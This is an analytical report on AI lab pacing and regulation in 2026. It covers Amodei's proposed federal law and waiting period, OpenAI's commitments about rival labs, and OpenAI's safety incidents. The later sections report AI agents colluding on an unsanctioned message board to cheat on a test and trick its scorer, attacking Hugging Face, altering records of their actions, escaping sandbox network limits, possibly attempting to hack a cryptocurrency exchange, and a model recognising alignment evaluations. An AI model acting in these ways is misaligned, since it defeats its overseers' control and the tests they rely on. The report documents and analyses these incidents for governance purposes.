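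In July, 1,134 staff at several leading AI companies had asked for something more ambitious in a public statement, which the subscribers' lawsuit cites. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Huamani described the statement as a call for the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The wording that the AI Futures Project quotes is more cautious, asking for government support for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace such development deliberately. Someone could sign that while thinking it too early to slow down, so the number of signatures shows wide support for being able to slow down, but not how many staff wanted to do so immediately.

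The statement asked for an international effort, and China is the main reason one might be necessary. An American law or an agreement between American labs would leave Chinese labs free to continue. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay that Chinese labs didn't match would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and a year's delay would use up all of it.

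Amodei still thinks the United States has room for some caution. His September plan called for coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips and so protect the lead that a slowdown would reduce. In November, he noted with approval that the White House had since agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't show either government what the other's labs are training.

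The forecaster Eli Lifland considers a lead of this size far too small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing.

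Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. The two men disagree mainly about how long safety research needs. In September, Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and a lead of up to a year, extended by export controls, might cover much of that. If safety research takes ten years, American labs could not plausibly have a long enough lead, and the position of Chinese labs would matter more than any agreement among American companies.

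### Amodei's plan for a law

On 30 November, the day OpenAI published its essay on shared limits, Amodei set out an early outline for federal legislation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Amodei proposed five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
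- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier lab with roughly the access of an employee.
- A lab would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors.
- Models that reached certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

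The rules on training and internal use are the biggest change from ordinary product regulation, which mostly begins when a company wants to sell something. A regulator with power only over sales would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei wants officials to follow a well-defined administrative process when they decide to block a model, so that they can't do it arbitrarily or in secret.

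Lifland supports the power to block but expects bitter arguments about it, because the science of assessing AI risk is still poor. An agency might have to tell a company to abandon a model worth billions on evidence that reasonable experts interpret differently. He still thinks this is better than leaving the decision to the company that wants to sell the model. To slow development, he would rather cap the computing power that labs use for AI research, so officials wouldn't have to judge whether each model is safe. Inspectors can also count chips much more reliably than they can assess a model's intentions.

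#### The waiting period

Amodei's speed limit deals with recursive self-improvement. He points out that this comes in degrees, and that labs have used AI for years to filter data and make their chips do mathematics more efficiently. At the extreme, AI would do all the work without human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI can't do that yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it. To draw a line in between, he suggests that for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" should not help make later frontier models more capable. A government agency could make the period much longer.

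A 75-day wait would delay progress by less than 75 days, because people and older models would keep working. Suppose the old model lets a lab do research at 3 times the unaided human pace and the new one would raise that to 4 times. During the wait, the lab does 225 days' worth of unaided research instead of 300. With the new model, it can make up the difference in about 19 days, so the wait delays it by that long. If the new model would have raised the pace to 9 times, the delay is 50 days. The rule therefore delays a lab only a little when a model is a small improvement and much more when it is a large one, which is also when people have the least time to understand what they have built.

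Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and would delay AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. He calls the wait a good first step and would make it longer.

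His assumption that every improvement counts is generous, as he says. Under Amodei's wording, a lab could try to split one large advance into ten small ones, none of them significant. Inspectors would also have to find out what researchers were using the new model for. A team that asks it why an older model cheats on tests is doing safety work, but the answer might also make training more efficient. Evaluators with ordinary staff access could read the team's requests and ask what they were for, which nobody could do from chip records.

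According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likes the waiting period but wants it to start only when the lab releases the model to the public. He reasons that a public release is risky, but much less risky than letting the model build its successor, so a lab that is afraid to do the first certainly shouldn't do the second. The change would also make the rule easier to enforce, because everyone can see when a company releases a model. But a lab in a hurry to start the waiting period would have a new reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready.

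### What Anthropic is doing without a law

Anthropic will try a shorter wait by itself. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that for 14 days after the company trains a model that "advances the frontier", it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security teams can use the model immediately. The company has also delayed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January, to protect its models better against theft and to improve alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the work wasn't finished. Parekh adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety and security.

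Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", given that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Because Anthropic's other research continues, Lifland's model suggests that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would achieve more if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over the research, delaying full automation by about two weeks and the later milestone by about four. Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, since a company can lose customers by releasing a model late even if the delay hardly changes when the technology becomes dangerous.

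It is hard to say how much the delay will cost Anthropic. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have liked something else in the news, but the rise doesn't support the idea that they would immediately punish a lab for slowing down a little.

Parekh describes these steps as experiments that Anthropic could drop. The gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require also fits the argument about competition fairly well, because he would accept a wait more than four times as long if his rivals had to accept it too. A critic could reply that if safety requires 60 days, Anthropic should wait 60 days now. Amodei's position is easier to defend if the danger from today's models is still low and the 14 days are mainly practice.

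Amodei also believes that competition can make labs safer, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This needs no agreement between rivals, so it raises no antitrust problem. But it works best for practices that make a lab more attractive to work for, and he admits that it is most powerful when Anthropic is ahead, which also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the standard at the top of this race is still far too low, and that a lab that races to superintelligence to set an example also encourages others to race.

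### How the two plans differ

OpenAI and Anthropic both want capability thresholds that a lab can pass only with good enough safeguards. They differ more over the institutions.

| | Altman and Brockman's essay | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Labs adopt shared standards, and "society" decides how far AI may exceed people | Congress passes a law, a federal agency applies it, and states may be stricter |
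| Who checks | Not specified | Government agencies or licensed testers, and evaluators inside each lab |
| What a breach costs | Not specified | The government can block the model, and the company remains liable for harm it causes through lack of reasonable care |

Companies often hope that obeying a regulation will protect them in court. Amodei wrote that complying with an AI law should not protect them from liability, and that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. Under these rules, a lab would have a reason to do more than the minimum, since a victim could still sue it for carelessness even if it had passed every official test.

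Neither liability nor the power to block a model works very well against secret training. An agency can't stop a training run it doesn't know about, and nobody can sue over harm that hasn't happened yet. If the harm were a permanent loss of human control, there might be no working court to sue in. A good law would therefore have to punish concealment, even when the hidden model turned out to be harmless, and protect employees who reported it.

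Labs could start on OpenAI's plan immediately, without persuading a president or Congress. Amodei's plan, like any mandatory rule, could also bind an American company that won't cooperate. Both plans still depend on some arrangement with China.

### How governments have responded

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September. He described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" and asked why industry leaders would want rules that could drive them into bankruptcy. On 19 September he said he was forming an AI task force and would appoint an "AI czar", but gave few details. His administration wants American labs to stay ahead of China, and Republicans in Congress have mostly sided with him.

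The White House has shifted its position slightly since then. Besides the hotline with China, there is now a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. So the administration has accepted some outside checking in principle, but it opposes an antitrust exemption and has shown little interest in a binding law.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have joined the calls for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI bills had largely stalled under the Republicans and expects that the White House might still be unwelcoming. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote the day after Amodei's essay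 that his proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

The British government already does some of the outside testing that Amodei wants American law to require. Its AI Security Institute tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This is a problem for any agreement that relies on test results.

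### Would strict rules protect the biggest companies?

Trump's officials called the labs' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Regulation can also keep competitors out. If evaluators, security and paperwork cost a frontier lab $100 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.2% of it on them, while a new company that had raised $300 million would spend a third of its money in the first year.

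Karpf (2026) raises a related objection to Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf agrees that an unrestrained race for customers and investment is likely to end badly. But Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down, and Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. A leading company that helps write the rules could choose ones that suit its existing methods.

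Amodei's plan partly addresses this by exempting companies far from the frontier. A start-up that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model would have nothing new to do. The exemption would be less help to a start-up that wanted to train a model as good as Anthropic's, because it would face the full burden of complying just as it became a serious competitor.

A capability threshold wouldn't protect the leading lab from its closest rivals, though, because it stops the leader first and lets the labs just behind catch up. Strict rules would probably hold back whichever lab was ahead while protecting the leading group as a whole, since few newcomers could afford to join it. Governments could reduce that advantage by paying for the evaluators, perhaps through a fee based on each lab's computing power, and by publishing the tests so that a new company knew in advance what it had to pass.

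## What has OpenAI said it would do if a rival moved faster?

The labs have no binding agreement on pace yet, so each decides for itself how to respond when a competitor pulls ahead. OpenAI has written about this several times since 2018, and its answers differ. It once promised to stop competing with a careful rival. Its more recent safety rules let it relax its own safeguards if a careless rival has already made the world more dangerous.

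### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2018, when it was a young nonprofit. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI therefore said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first.

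The rival would have to share OpenAI's broad aims, take safety seriously and come close to AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others succeed. In the 2013 race model, that attitude corresponds to zero enmity between teams, and the leader can then take every precaution.

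The difficulty is that OpenAI judges whether the conditions hold. A rival might put its own chance of building AGI within two years at 60% while OpenAI puts it at 40%, and then OpenAI would have no obligation to the rival. OpenAI might also think it was just as close to AGI as the rival. The Charter gives OpenAI a reason to keep competing until the conditions hold, since OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society.

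OpenAI cited the promise again later in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, describing it as a commitment to assist other organisations "instead of racing with them". The document listed the promise alongside the company's cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give OpenAI good incentives.

### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's set of rules for judging dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

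A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could create a kind of danger with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even while developing it.

The framework also deals with rivals. If another company develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and could then make the change only if it

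- judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledged the change
- kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shared information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement the same day, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a shorter version of the clause: if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". The full clause also covers a system that a rival has developed but not released.

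The case for the clause is strongest when the danger comes from users. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, while an equally capable rival model blocks only 80%. Criminals whom OpenAI turns away can go to the rival, so its stricter safeguards may prevent few attacks. They may also block honest security researchers whose requests look similar. If OpenAI blocked only 85%, it would let through 15 harmful requests in every 100 instead of one, but the number of successful attacks might hardly change.

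The case for loosening safeguards is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. A rival's careless model doesn't make OpenAI's model less likely to escape human control. Suppose the rival's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and OpenAI's has an independent 2% chance, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 11.8%. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until its model's risk reached 9%, it would still be more careful than its rival, but the total would rise to 18.1%. The condition about overall risk should therefore stop OpenAI from loosening its safeguards against the danger Altman described at DealBook, if the company assesses that risk honestly.

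### Does the least careful lab set the standard?

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and sought comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats from advanced AI. The obvious objection is that the least careful lab could set the standard for everyone. If the rival in the example cut its figure from 80% to 60%, OpenAI's minimum would fall too, even though OpenAI would have no new evidence that its own model was safer.

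OpenAI answered this objection in the clause, writing that it would stay more protective than the other developer "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". This would work quite well if every lab had the same rule, because the less careful of two labs could never cite the other as a reason to loosen its safeguards. But a lab without the rule could keep lowering its safeguards, and OpenAI could keep lowering its own as long as they remained slightly more protective.

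The condition about overall risk offers more protection, but OpenAI would compare its change with a world that the rival had already made more dangerous, and several small changes could each look harmless. OpenAI would also make this comparison itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

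OpenAI can take its rivals into account without using the clause, and so without the public acknowledgement that would give outsiders a chance to object. Whenever the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI doesn't have to announce that it has given this factor more weight, although it has promised to publish any context that was decisive in releasing a model.

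*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't say how sure it must be that its safeguards work. This makes the clause harder to police. If outsiders don't know how strong the safeguards had to be, they can't easily tell whether OpenAI has lowered its requirements or just interpreted them generously.

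### Which rules apply now?

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) said that the company "will evolve" the framework. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the company had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) called the plan a rewrite, a stronger word than OpenAI used.

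The 2025 version still seems to have been in use two weeks later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, rated Astra Critical and linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It doesn't appear to have published a newer version since, so the clause about rivals is probably unchanged.

In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. If version 2 was still in force in September, OpenAI hadn't made that update. For Critical models, version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. But the clause about rivals also covers Critical systems, so a reckless competitor could in principle give OpenAI grounds to soften even its strictest requirements.

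OpenAI published a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. The *Framework* says the company won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. The rule has no exception for a rival's behaviour. One of the risks it covers is loss of control, meaning people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

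That is a better rule for holding firm, but OpenAI decides what counts as acceptable. It also calls its tiers for grading loss-of-control risks exploratory, except for risks related to AI self-improvement. When OpenAI published the newer document, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the clause about rivals still matters.

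### What Altman's 2026 principles left out

Altman published *Our principles* on 26 April 2026, under five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He didn't mention a race between labs or repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing and start assisting. Desmarais (2026) compared the two documents in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a rival.

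That conclusion goes a little too far, because leaving out a promise does not withdraw it. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, but in a policy agenda that same month, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to its work. OpenAI has probably stopped planning around the promise without formally abandoning it. It would be hard to hold the company to it in any case, since the Charter gives no outsider the power to decide when the promise's conditions are met.

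Altman promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he didn't mention the Charter. That leaves it unclear whether OpenAI would still stop competing with a safer rival.

One possible reason for the omission is that Altman had become more worried about concentrated power. Desmarais reported that Altman had written on his blog earlier in April that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". Altman proposed sharing the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. Keeping the Charter's promise would do nearly the opposite, because the leading project would gain OpenAI's help and lose a competitor. But having many competitors doesn't give any of them more time for safety, which the promise was meant to provide.

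Sharing the technology widely could add to the pressure. TechRadar's *‘We will learn quickly and course-correct’* pointed out that in practice it usually means shipping faster and reaching more users, so OpenAI might have to become even more competitive. Altman would presumably reply that he also expects periods when OpenAI must work with "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. Those efforts could include rivals, but this asks less of OpenAI than the Charter did, because OpenAI would still be competing once the problems were solved.

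The principles are stricter than the Preparedness Framework in one respect. In a passage about how much freedom to give users, Altman wrote that OpenAI should err on the side of caution when it is uncertain and relax constraints "with more evidence". A rival's weaker safeguards are not evidence that OpenAI's own model is safe, so if OpenAI applied this idea consistently, it would wait to loosen its safeguards until it had learned more about its models.

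### The argument for moving quickly

In July 2025, the podcaster Theo Von asked Altman whether AI development should slow down. Altman described an intense race between the leading companies. He said that if OpenAI didn't move quickly, someone else would, and the fate of AI could slip away from the people most mindful of its social consequences. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as ‘this weird emergent thing’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) paraphrases these remarks, so they are limited evidence of company policy.

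For the argument to work, OpenAI must be more careful than its rivals even after it has hurried. It must also gain enough from hurrying to make up for the extra danger. Suppose that OpenAI's AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the company takes its time, and the rival's has a 40% chance. If each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is 25%. Now suppose that hurrying raises OpenAI's chance of winning to 80%:

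| Risk from OpenAI's AI if it hurries | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 15% | 20% |
| 21.25% | 25% |
| 30% | 32% |

In the last row, OpenAI is still safer than its rival, but hurrying has made the world more dangerous. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why "someone worse might win" is not enough to justify hurrying.

The example also assumes that the rival doesn't react. If the rival hurries too, OpenAI may end up with the same 50% chance of winning as before, and both companies will have taken more risk for nothing. The rival may believe just as sincerely that it is the more responsible company.

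Eleven months later, Altman cited the same pressure as a reason for coordination. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called the incentives around commercial and national competition "hard to escape" and wanted an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. This is a better answer than asking every company to trust its own judgement about how fast to move, but it doesn't cover what OpenAI should do while no such organisation exists.

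### If a careless rival took the lead

Suppose a rival releases a model that is more capable than any of OpenAI's but has weaker safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI has a similar model almost ready, and needs two more months to finish its own safeguards. Its published statements would leave it with these obligations and choices:

| Statement | What OpenAI would have to do | What it could still choose |
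|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018 | Nothing, because the rival isn't safety-conscious | Keep competing |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Finish its safeguards, unless it meets the conditions for lowering them | Lower them and release sooner if it meets those conditions |
| Altman's interview, July 2025 | Nothing, as this was an argument and not a rule | Move quickly to stay ahead of less careful companies |
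| Altman's principles, April 2026 | Be cautious while it is uncertain about harm | Decide how to respond to the rival |
| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Hold the model back while the risk is above acceptable levels | Decide what level is acceptable |
| Altman and Pachocki's plan, June 2026 | Nothing immediate | Seek international help to slow everyone down |

The Charter and the Preparedness Framework both give OpenAI more freedom because the rival is careless. If the rival were careful and close to AGI, the Charter would require OpenAI to stop competing with it and help it. The framework may allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but would give it no grounds to do so if the rival were careful.

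OpenAI could still spend the two months finishing its safeguards without breaking any of these commitments. The framework says only that OpenAI "could" adjust, and only Altman's 2025 argument counts against waiting. The November essay, in which he and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, supports waiting if control is at stake. It offers less guidance about a model that is dangerous for other reasons.

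The Preparedness Framework also doesn't stop OpenAI from racing while keeping its safeguards. OpenAI could move researchers from other projects, train a stronger successor sooner and release it as soon as the safeguards passed. The framework sets no minimum time for testing, so a company under pressure could formally keep all its requirements while giving its staff fewer days to find out whether a model met them.

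## What did OpenAI do in 2026 when safety and speed conflicted?

OpenAI's own rules leave it free to choose its speed in most situations, so its conduct is better evidence of its priorities than the rules are. In the second half of 2026, the company twice paused training of its most advanced models after AI agents escaped from the environments meant to contain them. It also released its most capable models so far, dismissed three safety researchers and lost the man who says he led the writing of its safety reports.

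### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a digital environment meant to have no access to the internet or other systems. Hundreds of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI and outside investigators published their findings in August, which some reports wrongly give as the date of the attack.

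The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI safety. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July to help each other cheat on the test. The cheating led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of them joined. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. Some also tried to alter the records of their actions, though the investigators rarely found signs that the agents wanted to deceive people.

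This was an accidental loss of control on a small scale. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to give the agents more freedom, and most of the agents seem to have been seeking a better score, not power. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, twelve days after an agent set up the message board. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using similar boards during training since May.

METR and Redwood took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But their agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been good enough or how far the break-in went. The investigation is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did in one week of July, but almost none about whether OpenAI had moved too fast.

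OpenAI wrote in August that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training and testing run in which models used tools. Wider monitoring takes computing power, so a lab in a race has a reason to skip it. OpenAI may also just have misjudged where the danger was. Brockman wrote on his personal blog that the break-in "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. A company that underestimates a danger will guard against it too little even if it has no rivals, so the break-in is better evidence for Altman's point that people can lose control of AI by accident than for his point about competition.

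### What OpenAI gave up over the summer

As soon as it learned of the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research jobs where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job what could restart. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described a pause in "some aspects" of training.

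The new safeguards will take up computing power and staff time for as long as OpenAI keeps them. Detectors now check every token that a monitored model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

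OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. With a fixed number of chips, the company would get about 17% less of that work done (1 − 1/1.2), equivalent to losing 61 days a year. The monitoring could therefore be a much bigger sacrifice than a two-week pause, although it covers only part of OpenAI's computing and the extra computing power needed varies a lot between jobs.

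Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety, and Brockman has said that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to safety work. The amount of production work lost depends on how long they stay there. Three months would take up about 6% of a year's production engineering (a quarter of the staff for a quarter of the year), while a permanent move would take up 25%.

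The move might even speed up a release. A company in a hurry would put more people on safety work if that were the slowest step. For example, a model might need 8 weeks of production work and, at the same time, 12 weeks of safety work. Moving a quarter of the production engineers to safety would lengthen production to about 11 weeks. If their help also cut the safety work to 11 weeks, the model would be ready a week sooner. The reassignment is good evidence that OpenAI saw safety as urgent, but weaker evidence that it accepted falling behind.

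OpenAI was still competing. In mid-August, Brockman was building a leadership team that he hoped would help the company overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses, according to a source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). That week, it became known that several senior people were leaving OpenAI, including its head of safety and its head of ethics.

The Financial Times reported that in July, the month of the break-in, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. In late September, an OpenAI employee, Micah Carroll, still had the title of preparedness lead for recursive self-improvement, so at least some of the work had survived. The title doesn't show whether the team kept its size or influence.

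### Astra, released between two pauses

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. It promised to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

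OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. It is hard to say how much of that time was a real delay without knowing the original launch date. But OpenAI did delay some work on a model because of what the model might be able to do, before anyone had reported harm from it. That is closer to what Altman later asked of the whole industry than a pause after an accident would have been.

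The day before the release, Altman predicted in an interview with Axios that progress on safety would determine how fast companies like his moved. He also said that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that it had "all gone quite well so far". The second remark seems odd so soon after the break-in, but he may have been thinking of the whole history of AI. He based the case for caution on how quickly the models were improving, and said he wouldn't base it on one incident.

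On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't publicly disclosed the activity, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Two weeks later, the company asked for common industry-wide rules on incident reporting. Its failure to disclose the posts is a good argument for making those rules compulsory.

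On 15 September, Altman went further than his prediction to Axios about the pace of AI and set a standard that people could hold OpenAI to. In an interview for Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he argued that OpenAI shouldn't train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it and that it would follow human intent. He said the company had to be willing to pause, slow down or hold a model back until it had one. "We will not put the world in harm's way to get there," he said. OpenAI had to stop again five days later.

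### The September pause

On 20 September, OpenAI was testing an agent on a task that involved searching for information. The agent was not supposed to have internet access, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI disclosed this on Friday 25 September. Carroll wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped", so nobody at the company could run those models, even for tests. OpenAI said it would keep training paused until it had confirmed the gap was closed and had attacked its own system in further tests.

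OpenAI resumed both training and internal use on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Kahn dates the escape to 20 September, which fits the other events much better than the Reuters report's date of 2 September. The stoppage therefore lasted at most eleven days, and at least six if it began no later than the announcement.

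| | Summer pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The attack on Hugging Face | An agent's escape on 20 September |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the riskiest research jobs | Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks for the main pause, longer for the largest training run and some other jobs | Between six and eleven days |
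| Main changes | Stronger sandboxes and much wider monitoring | No internet access during frontier training, and a campaign to find other ways out |

This was the first escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its new safeguards in August. Kahn concluded that the August improvements were insufficient. That seems right, though this failure was much smaller than the one in July, when hundreds of agents attacked another company. OpenAI's September report describes one agent that briefly gained limited internet access. The incident may have gone further than the report describes. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

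Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September, three days after the escape and two days before OpenAI disclosed it. He promised that OpenAI would slow down again, and that promise would soon look more reliable than his audience could have known. But the diplomats were discussing rapid incident reporting without knowing about the latest incident at OpenAI. Five days isn't long to investigate an escape, and OpenAI reported this one much faster than it had reported the wiki posts.

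OpenAI's pause also didn't change its plans. On 21 September, the day after the escape, it published the standards paper that listed an automated AI researcher among its goals. Such a system would run many experiments with little supervision, so it would need better containment than OpenAI had used for the agents that had just escaped. OpenAI can reasonably answer that it was fixing the containment first, but that answer holds only if it waits for the fixes to work.

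KSL reported that on 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI had probably restarted before the system was secure enough. But it had also let outsiders look for weaknesses and say publicly that they had found some, which a company that cared only about appearances wouldn't have done. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

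### The dismissals and a resignation

By early October, the press was reporting that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 9 October and accused the three of a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

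Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was part of his job. An outsider can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. A lab needs to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule for a good cause. But evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look, and staff may now say less if they don't know what could get them dismissed. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the case had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing its rules on what employees may tell an evaluator.

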